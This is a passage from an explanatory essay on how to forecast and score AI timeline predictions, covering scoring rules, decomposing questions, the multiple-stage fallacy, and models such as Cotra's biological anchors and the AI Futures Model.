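The invented team's forecasts show how little forecasters can learn from one result. If a system masters month-long tasks by the end of 2030, the members who said 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10% will have Brier scores of 0.0025, 0.04, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.81. If none does, the ranking reverses. Either the member who said 95% or the member who said 10% will have the best score, even if the true chance was 60%, as the middle member said. The team will also have to wait until 2031 for its scores, and someone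 whose median is 2050 may wait much longer. Some forecasts have now been scored after 25 years, but few forecasters could have used the results to improve.

### Asking many short-range questions

The team could instead ask many questions about AI that will resolve soon. It could write 100 for 2027, such as whether METR will publish a time horizon above a given length by June, or how much a named company will spend on data centres. The members would then have a usable forecasting record within a year.

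That record would contain less information than 100 independent results, because one surprising model could make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. If each pair of scores on *n* questions has correlation *ρ*, the average score is only as reliable as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent scores. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine. The team would do better to forecast chips, revenue, regulation and research as well as test results.

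AI forecasters can get feedback much faster than people can. FutureSearch gives them batches of at least a thousand already resolved questions, with a frozen copy of the web from before the answers were known, and grades a full run within hours. People can't practise this way on recent events because they remember what happened.

A good score also needs to be compared with a baseline. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, ForecastBench compares people and AI systems on questions that take from a week to ten years to resolve. On some questions, the forecasters can see a market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions had done worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it. A forecaster could therefore get a respectable score by copying the market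 price. The invented team should compare its scores with those it would have got by extending last year's trends.

The larger doubt is whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. Kokotajlo acknowledged that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five, ten or twenty. He still thought the project had identified general habits of good reasoning, because people who were accurate on some kinds of question were usually accurate on others. For AI in particular, though, forecasters' short-range accuracy has not correlated with their long-range beliefs. Ranking forecasters by their short-range scores can help identify overconfidence, but not whose long-range median is right.

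### Rewarding people for predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. Organisers split forecasters with strong records into two independent groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to try to be accurate, the best way to match its median is to try to be accurate too.

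That expectation is essential. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 0 without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The modelled answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one participant will always do the modelling, and that anyone else who did it would reach the same answer.

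Friends in opposite groups could also collude, and someone with private information has a reason to withhold it. The proposed remedy for withholding is to use large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups in June 2021 and asked them ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices less than four weeks later. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and they awarded the control group's prizes by lottery. The median participant's error was below the control group's average by 0.53 standard deviations in the accuracy group, 0.52 in the matching group and 0.34 in the control group.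 The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable.

On a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group, at 0.51 against 0.61. But this measure was not proper, because it added up the squared distances between the true value and each of five percentiles, so a participant would have minimised her expected error by giving the same number for all five. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether reciprocal scoring produces the honest ranges needed for AI timelines.

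The result may also not hold for distant events. The superforecasters whom participants tried to match were themselves competing for prizes based on real outcomes, a check that a panel forecasting 2050 would not have. If the invented team's member at 95% expects another group's median to be 60%, reciprocal scoring rewards her for reporting 60%, and she may never share her reasons for the higher figure. Todd found that nearly every group had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, which suggests that a shared error of this kind is a serious possibility. The organisers could reduce the damage by recording each person's own forecast separately from their prediction of the others' forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range risks but acknowledge that the gains may be limited to the next one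 to five years.

A related method, proxy scoring, needs no extra predictions. Organisers measure how far each ordinary forecast is from the crowd's combined forecast. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues developed the method in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* to score forecasters before events resolved. It can identify skilled people early. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups chosen for this kind of agreement, and even single forecasters, later came close to the accuracy of much larger crowds. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock have the same aim in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (2023), a working paper that appeared in *Management Science* in 2025, according to Tetlock's *Vita*. Knowing sooner whom to ask would help the team, but it would not show whether the people chosen were right about AI, especially if they shared a mistaken assumption.

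### Scoring a long forecast as its dates pass

A distribution over dates also makes a prediction about every year along the way. If *f* is again the yearly chance, the log score for an arrival in 2029 splits into yearly parts:

−ln *P*(2029) = −ln(1 − *f*₂₀₂₇) − ln(1 − *f*₂₀₂₈) − ln *f*₂₀₂₉.

The team can therefore add each part as the year ends without changing the final score or anyone's incentive to be honest. If the five members assume constant yearly chances and nothing happens in 2027, the member at 95% gets a penalty of 0.75 and the member at 10% gets 0.03. The 95% forecast implied a 47% chance of an uneventful year and the 10% forecast implied a 97% chance, so the year's outcome favors the 10% forecast, but only by about two to one.

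This works much more slowly for people who expect later dates. Suppose one forecaster gives the event a constant 7% chance each year, which puts her median about ten years away, and another gives it 2%, which puts his about 34 years away. Each year without the event favours his forecast by a factor of only 0.98/0.93, or about 1.05, so it would take 44 such years to favour it by ten to one. Until the event happens, whoever expects it latest always has the best running score, and someone who says "never" has a perfect one.

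The team can learn faster by also forecasting easier milestones, such as 80% success on day-long and week-long tasks. If a member gives a 20% chance that a system will master week-long tasks by the end of 2028, and one does so in 2027, she can examine her error in time to revise her date for month-long tasks. She should bring that date forward if month-long tasks mostly require more of the same skills, but her error is weaker evidence about that date if they also require a system to notice its own mistakes over several weeks.

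## Breaking the question into parts

When a member of the invented team says that a system will probably master month-long tasks by the end of 2030, her forecast combines judgements about how long a task current systems can do, how fast that length is growing, and whether anything will interrupt the growth. Decomposition means estimating such parts separately and then combining them by a stated rule.

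### Products, chains and simulations

The simplest form is a *product of quantities*, which is suitable when the forecaster knows more about the quantities being multiplied than about the total. For example, *Forecasting Principles* (Green, Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) recommends predicting road deaths by forecasting the miles that passengers travel and the death rate per million miles, then multiplying the two. People expect the mileage to grow and the death rate to fall, so each part is easier to extrapolate than the total. Forecasters can also split a total into a sum, for instance by predicting a company's sales of each product and adding them up.

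A *chain of conditional steps* fits an event that cannot happen unless several others happen first. The forecaster estimates the probability of the first step, then the probability of the second in a world where the first has happened, and so on. The recombined probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This product covers one route to the event. If there is another route, and the two can't both happen, she calculates a separate product for it and adds the two products.

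A *simulation* is suitable when the parts influence one another over time. Better AI might speed up AI research, for example, so the rate of progress would depend on the level already reached. The forecaster writes equations that link the parts and gives each input a probability distribution. A computer then runs the simulation thousands of times, each time drawing a value for each input and working forward month by month until the milestone arrives or a cut-off date passes. The date by which half the runs have reached the milestone is the median, and the share that don't reach it by the cut-off date is the probability that it arrives later or never. Extra runs reduce only the noise from random draws, so they can't correct for a wrong equation.

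In his 2013 essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser called the institute's model, *The Uncertain Future*, a simple toy and hoped for successors as sophisticated as climate models. Forecasters have since built several detailed timeline models.

### A timeline as a product

The team can write its date as a product of two quantities. The members assume, again with invented figures, that the 80% time horizon is 4 hours at the start of 2027. Their target of 167 hours is about 42 times as long, so the horizon has to double log₂(167/4), or about 5.4, times. If each doubling takes 5 months, the wait is

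5.4 × 5 = 27 months,

which puts the milestone at about the end of March 2029.

Because errors in a product multiply, the team expresses the uncertainty in each input as a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. A standard deviation of 0.3 on this scale means that a typical error multiplies or divides the figure by *e*^0.3, or 1.35. The team assigns 0.3 to the number of doublings and 0.4 to the doubling time, so one standard deviation either way covers 4.0 to 7.3 doublings and 3.4 to 7.5 months per doubling.

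If *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the two standard deviations and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, the log-scale standard deviation of the product is

√(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂).

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a natural-log scale. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so the team divides and multiplies 27 months by about 2.3.

| Correlation between the errors | Log-scale standard deviation | 90% range |
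|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 15 to 49 months |
| 0 | 0.50 | 12 to 61 months |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 10 to 73 months |
| 1 | 0.70 | 9 to 85 months |

Errors in the number of doublings and the time per doubling are quite likely to be positively correlated, so they would cancel less than independent errors, where an overestimate of one part often coincides with an underestimate of the other. If the test tasks are tidier than real programming, the team has overestimated the present horizon, and more doublings remain than it thinks. Tidy tasks may also have made past progress look faster than it was, in which case each doubling would also take longer than the team thinks.

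The team can also use the distribution to answer its original question. The end of 2030 is 48 months away, and the chance of arrival by then is about 88% if the errors are independent and 83% if their correlation is 0.5.

### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Splitting a question helps only if the recombined estimate is more accurate than a direct one. A member whose direct guesses at the date have a log-scale error of 0.8 would do better using the team's recombined estimate, but a member with an error of 0.4 would do worse. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives three conditions: the whole should be hard to estimate, the parts should be proportionally easier, and the parts' errors should not have a strong positive correlation. If two parts are each overestimated by 20%, their product is 44% too high.

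A forecaster can meet all three conditions and still leave something out. The team's calculation gives the date when a system gains the ability, but the resolution criteria require a public result on month-long tasks. If testing and publication take another six months, the median moves to 33 months and the chance of meeting the deadline falls from 88% to 81%. The range also excludes the effects of wars, new laws and deliberate slowdowns, unless the team allowed for them when it estimated the doubling time.

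The structure of a decomposition can also be wrong. Multiplying by a single doubling time assumes that every doubling takes the same time. If each one instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls from 27 months to 22, and if each takes 10% more, it rises to 34. A forecaster can keep refining the 5-month figure without noticing that she has assumed it will stay constant.

### Experiments on decomposition

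Most of the experiments asked people to estimate facts that the researchers could look up. MacGregor and Armstrong began by reanalysing two earlier studies. In one of them, six problems involved numbers of more than seven digits about which participants disagreed widely, such as how much mail post offices handled. Direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 99, and decomposed estimates by a factor of 3. For five smaller and more familiar quantities, including the numbers of physicians and marriages, decomposition raised the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

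They then gave ten new problems to 280 people, randomly assigning each person to estimate either the whole or its parts. The table shows the typical factor by which estimates were wrong on seven of the problems, where 1 means exactly right.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Estimated directly | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
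| Area in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants in a year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six large quantities, although only three of the improvements were statistically significant. It worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. For the large quantities, the median error factor fell from about 27 to 8, roughly a threefold improvement. MacGregor and Armstrong call this "approximately a 20-fold improvement" because they subtracted one factor from the other instead of dividing.

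People have little sense of the scale of very large numbers. A misprint in Armstrong's 1975 paper gave the number of cards that listeners sent to a radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the figure and nobody questioned it, though it would have required more than a dozen cards from every person on Earth.

Decomposition failed badly on the question about immigrants because it made a four-digit answer depend on a much larger number, the US population. Participants' median estimate of the population was wrong by a factor of about two. Forecasts of AI timelines could have the same problem. The answer is usually a modest number of years, but some decompositions require estimates of computing requirements with more than twenty digits. Forecasters should look up or measure whatever they can instead of guessing.

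Decomposition also did little to reduce people's overconfidence. Participants who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. Those who estimated the parts expected 33%, but 9% were. Decomposition helped people avoid enormous errors, but it didn't make them more likely to get close to the right answer.

*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (MacGregor, 2001), a review of the experimental work, advises decomposing a question only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. Accuracy is the safer test, given how overconfident the 1994 participants were. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) summarises the review's results as three studies of 31 highly uncertain problems, in which decomposition reduced the median error ratio by 36%, 50% and 67%. Green and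 colleagues, summarising the same review in 2010, reported a 42% reduction across 15 tests with high uncertainty. The two summaries evidently count the tests differently, but both report a substantial gain where uncertainty was high.

Many of the other tests that Armstrong and colleagues collected involve adding up estimates of parts. Economists who forecast US air travel separately for 179 airports and added up the results had about half the error of a single national forecast. In a study of software projects, teams that added up estimates for the parts had errors 49% smaller than teams that estimated the whole directly. But two teams that recalled details of similar past projects had errors 54% smaller than the teams that added up parts. The study covered only two projects, but it suggests that a good comparison can be more useful than a detailed breakdown, at least where forecasters can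 agree on which comparison to use.

Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time Series by level and change*, tested a split similar to the team's, separating the present level of US hotel and lodging sales from their future change. Armstrong and colleagues report that combining two estimates of the present level reduced percentage errors by 29% with one forecasting model and 45% with another. The invented team should therefore look for a second measurement of the present time horizon, because an error in that starting value carries through to the forecast date.

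None of this tests whether people should multiply probabilities to forecast a single event, as *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* points out. It quotes a review warning that the parts may be less familiar or harder to think about than the whole, and that a long list of judgements may tire the person making them. AI forecasting agents have scored significantly better on a set of automatically generated questions when they broke the questions into parts. But those questions resolved within months, so the result provides little evidence about chains of steps that stretch over decades.

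### Long chains and the estimate of under 1%

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give a tiny result even when each step looks likely. Ten steps at 60% give 0.6%, while ten at 90% give 35%. Small errors in the same direction also compound. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance but the forecaster puts each at 80%, she gets 11% instead of 35%.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) contains the best-known chain about AI timelines. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting competitions. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. They interpreted the contest's milestone strictly, requiring that by 2043 AI be deployed at scale and able to do nearly all valuable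 work at human cost or less. They gave each step in the chain a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
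| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five steps alone give 1.1%, so the possible derailments account for little of the reduction. The lowest probability for any single step, 16%, is itself calculated from several estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and they give an 80% chance that AGI will need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of that, in either direction. They also estimate that computer hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and will improve by no more than about 100 times within 15 years. They get 16%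 by combining the distributions for the computing power needed and for hardware progress. Because the range for computing power is so wide, this figure depends heavily on judgement.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics call the misuse of such chains the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Their standard example, set out in *multiple stage fallacy*, is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 75%. The 2% may have been reasonable in advance, but it was less defensible to claim that someone who had passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the others.

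The entry describes three errors. People use a step's probability today instead of its probability given that the earlier steps have happened. They treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a contested convention. And they prefer to assign moderate probabilities, so adding steps pushes the answer towards zero. Yudkowsky goes further and calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

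An invented example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose that AI is either easy or hard to build, with equal probability. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success. If it is hard, each has a 25% chance. Before learning which is true, a forecaster would correctly give every step 60%, and multiplying those figures gives 0.6%. The real chance that all ten succeed is

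½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.25¹⁰,

or about 30%. Each success is evidence that AI is easy, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 60% for the first step to 80% for the second, 90% for the third and 94% for the fourth. A forecaster who leaves them all at 60% underestimates the answer by a factor of 50.

Multiplication can be defended on the grounds that the formula for conditional probabilities is always true. An event with several necessary steps cannot be more probable than its least probable step, and most serious plans have several necessary steps. The example of easy and hard AI also supports this defence, because a forecaster who multiplied the correct conditional probabilities would have got 30%. Yudkowsky's objection is about how well people can estimate those probabilities. It is hard for people to imagine a surprising success and then revise their other beliefs as much as they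 would if it had really happened.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the criticism. They concede that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they deny making either the first or the second error. They say they chose generic steps that any route would have to include, and adjusted their figures to fit a world on course for AGI. In that world they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster, which raises some probabilities, but they also expect a higher risk of war and regulation, which lowers others.

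Readers can test the later figures by imagining that the first three steps have happened: the algorithms exist, the systems learn faster than people, and each one costs less than $25 an hour to run. The other seven figures multiply to just over 10%. If the first three steps were completed in 2042, 10% would be too high, because factories take years to build. If they were completed in 2032, the systems would have eleven years to help design robots and chips, and companies would have an enormous incentive to pay for them. The 10% has to be an average over all the possible dates, so someone who thinks the early dates are likely should reject it as too low, even if she accepts that every step is necessary.

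The strict definition makes a low estimate easier to defend, but it also narrows what the estimate covers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect "stunning advancements" within twenty years, and they do not count superhuman AGI as transformative if it is expensive.

*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which a forecaster can make an event seem more likely than it is by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance for each is 3%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26%.

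### Checking a decomposition

The first check is to estimate the whole directly, preferably before calculating the product, so that the result doesn't influence the guess. Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy score in a recent RAND tournament, told RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* that he first uses historical data to find how often similar events happen, and only then builds a model. In the invented team, the middle member's direct estimate for the end of 2030 was 60%, while the product gave 88%. She may have underestimated how quickly repeated doublings add up, or allowed for a slowdown that the product leaves out. MacGregor and Armstrong report that people given two conflicting estimates tend to settle between them. That is reasonable if she can't explain the gap, but if she can, she should correct whichever estimate is wrong.

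A second decomposition can help her find the cause. The team might use a chain in which a developer has a capable system by mid-2030 (85%), someone has month-long tasks to test it on (85%), and a result is public by the end of the year (90%). These invented figures multiply to 65%. Most of the difference from 88% comes from testing and publication, which the team's earlier calculation left out. Agreement between the two methods would have been reassuring only if they had used different evidence, because two models that extrapolate the same trend will share its errors.

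Finally, the team should vary one input at a time to see which matters most. Assuming that errors in the inputs are independent and the central estimate stays the same, it can calculate how much the 90% range would shrink if it learned one input exactly.

| What the team learns exactly | 90% range |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 12 to 61 months |
| The number of doublings | 14 to 52 months |
| The doubling time | 16 to 44 months |

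Researching the doubling time would help more, if the two took the same effort to investigate. Even knowing it exactly would leave a range of more than two years.

This check can mislead when several inputs are wrong together. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain, setting the probability of low running costs to 100% raises the final probability from 0.4% to only 2.5%, and no other single change raises it as much. But if the three lowest probabilities all rise to 80%, perhaps because one discovery means AI is much cheaper to run, trains faster and needs fewer chips, the final probability is 7%.

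## Timeline models built from parts

The invented team's calculation had two inputs, the number of doublings still needed and the time each would take. Researchers have built timeline models the same way, but with many more inputs. The best-known early one dates from 2020, so forecasters can now compare its inputs with what happened.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built that model while working at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked when a developer would first be able to afford to train a transformative model. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she described the effect of such a model as making economic growth about ten times faster. A developer can afford such a model once

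spending × computing power per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ computing power required.

Researchers measure the computing power used in training by counting arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra finished her report, took about 10²³ operations.

Nobody knew how many operations a transformative model would take, so Cotra used estimates from biology, which she called anchors. One is the number of operations a human brain performs over a lifetime. Another, far larger, is the number that animal brains performed over all of evolution. The other anchors start from a model comparable in size to the brain or the genome and estimate how much training it would need. *Grokking Bioanchors*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that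 all of them were much too low. Epoch AI gives 10²⁴ operations for the low end of the lifetime anchor and 10⁵² for the high end of the evolution anchor.

For a brain-sized model, the computation needed for training depends heavily on the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it acted. A model predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one running a research project might get it after a year. The computation needed is the model's operations per second multiplied by the horizon in seconds and the number of training examples. The table uses illustrative figures of 10¹⁶ operations per second and 20 trillion examples.

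| Effective horizon | Operations needed | Cost in 2020 | Cost in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 × 10²⁹ | $2 trillion | $30 million |
| 1,000 seconds | 2 × 10³² | $2 quadrillion | $30 billion |
| 1 year | 6 × 10³⁶ | $60 quintillion | $1 quadrillion |

The costs are based on Cotra's estimates that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that this amount would double about every two and a half years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the number of operations needed in each such period. Eight of these periods fit between 2020 and 2040, so the two trends together cut the cost by a factor of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, by 2040. Her last input was how much a developer would be willing to spend on one training run. For each year, she then added up the probabilities of all the requirements that a developer could afford by then.

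The model gave an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Two years later, Cotra moved her personal median to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She now thought that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, since the resulting systems could automate everything else. Automating AI research is a narrower job than automating science in general and might need only short horizons. She also found that she had underestimated how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting this error brings the date forward by less than two years if the computing power available to developers grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. Cotra attributed most of the revision to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

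### Which inputs later evidence changed

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten) compares the model with six years of data, drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of computing power, but she left out the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimates that they became three times as efficient each year. Overall, "effective" computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 that Cotra's inputs implied.

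Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and a transformative model at about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant rates, the time needed to close it is as follows.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting one input removes nine of the ten years. Cotra expected spending to slow eventually, so her median was later than this simple calculation suggests. But the effect is similar in more detailed models. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her approach to account for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, it gave 2030.

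Cotra had acknowledged doing "very little research" on algorithmic progress. Her main source found that the computing power needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two and a half years because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined test would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Even a halving time of 16 months would have been too slow, giving 18 years in the table above.

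Alexander concluded that the method worked but one bad estimate made the answer wrong. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had already settled what date would sound reasonable, and that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else. Alexander replied that she had only one usable study, which left little room for adjustment. The commenter pointed to her 2022 revision, in which she shortened her timeline through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. The revision shows that she had plenty of room to reach a different date, but not that social pressure influenced her choices.

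*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the computing requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it wrong. Alexander agrees that some anchors now look poor. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, so a one-second horizon was evidently not enough, and he doubts that a horizon of years is necessary. But the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and he reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. This supports the average more than the reasoning behind it, because nobody has yet trained a transformative model and measured how much computing it required.

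Cotra's model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers for algorithmic progress and the price of computing power. A model's range of dates can be too narrow if its most important input is fixed, even when another input varies over 28 orders of magnitude.

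### Other people's inputs

In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a timeline model much like Cotra's that replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computing power used to train a language model and how well it predicts text. Epoch AI used them to estimate how much training would make a language model's writing very hard to distinguish from a person's, even over long passages. With its default inputs, which mostly extend past trends, the Direct Approach gives a median of 2036. Epoch AI did not present this as its staff's overall view.

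Both models keep their inputs separate, so anyone can replace individual inputs. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about some of the same quantities. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar put the tournament's median answers into both models. Hadshar reports these results for the Direct Approach.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
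|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median date from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Panel's direct forecast for 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

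Growth in spending explains more of the difference in dates than anything else. Some forecasters thought the cost of training had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, and one team wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over. The panel's ranges for growth are much narrower than Epoch AI's, even though they are supposed to cover 90% of the possibilities and Epoch AI's only 80%. The estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year is well above both panels' ranges, but the tournament's question was about image classifiers, so the estimate does not directly prove the forecasters wrong.

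Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that, with the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of about 2080. The calculation keeps Cotra's distribution for the computing requirement, which the tournament didn't ask about. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* calls that distribution a very important driver of the output, so the result depends heavily on Cotra's beliefs as well as the superforecasters'.

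Both models still give far higher probabilities than the same people gave when asked directly. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35% by 2070, compared with their direct forecast of 3.75%. If transformative AI requires enough computing power, and the superforecasters accept 35% as the chance of having it by 2070, they must think there is only about an 11% chance that the AI would follow by then. They could defend that view, because the survey counted AI as transformative only if it led to a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, and a capable system might take decades to have that effect. Cotra herself thought her model would overstate the chance of transformative AI for the first few years, because data, testing or regulation could delay it after the computing power became affordable.

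The direct forecasts also have problems, because some of the answers are inconsistent. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, but a higher chance by 2070. The experts gave 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within fifty years, by the end of 2072. So the gap between model and forecast doesn't prove that the forecasters' view was better informed. Some of them had probably not worked out what their own beliefs about computing power and spending implied.

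### The shape of the curve in AI 2027

Later models pay more attention to what AI systems can already do. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median at the time the group began writing. An accompanying model extrapolated METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. It allowed two main kinds of growth: exponential, in which every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

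In 2025 titotal published a long critique of this model. The main objection was that the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the result, while the data could not show which shape was right. The arithmetic is simple. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes 10% less time, then *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 10*D* × (1 − 0.9^*n*),

which can never exceed 10*D*. The table assumes a first doubling of 4.5 months.

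| Increase in time horizon | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 5 | 23 months | 18 months |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 1 million times | 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| 1 trillion times | 40 | 180 months | 44 months |

On the superexponential curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. A forecaster could underestimate the remaining distance by a factor of a million and hardly change the date. METR's measurements, the intended evidence for the forecast, therefore have little influence on it. They also cannot easily distinguish the two curves, which differ little over the first few doublings. titotal also found that the model's curve fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly when extended backwards in time.

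The authors corrected some errors in response but defended superexponential growth as a possibility. Their best argument is that an AI able to do everything a person can do would have no limit on the length of task it could complete, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so growth would have to accelerate at some point to reach that level. This makes eventual acceleration plausible, but it does not show that the acceleration has started, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last instead of 2%.

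The model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to the truth.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the group replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive. Like Cotra's model, it compares the effective computing power available with the amount required. In the original version, the group estimated how time horizons lengthen as effective computing power grows, judged what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and calculated the computing power required to reach it.

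The model then simulates progress towards that amount. More chips and more researchers drive this progress, and AI adds a feedback loop by helping to write research code, which leads to better algorithms and more capable AI. The growth rates from Alexander's essay give a rough idea of how strong this loop could be. Effective computing power grew by about one order of magnitude a year, and algorithms contributed nearly half of that. If AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, growth would rise to about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, and a gap of three orders of magnitude would close in 2 years instead of 2.9.

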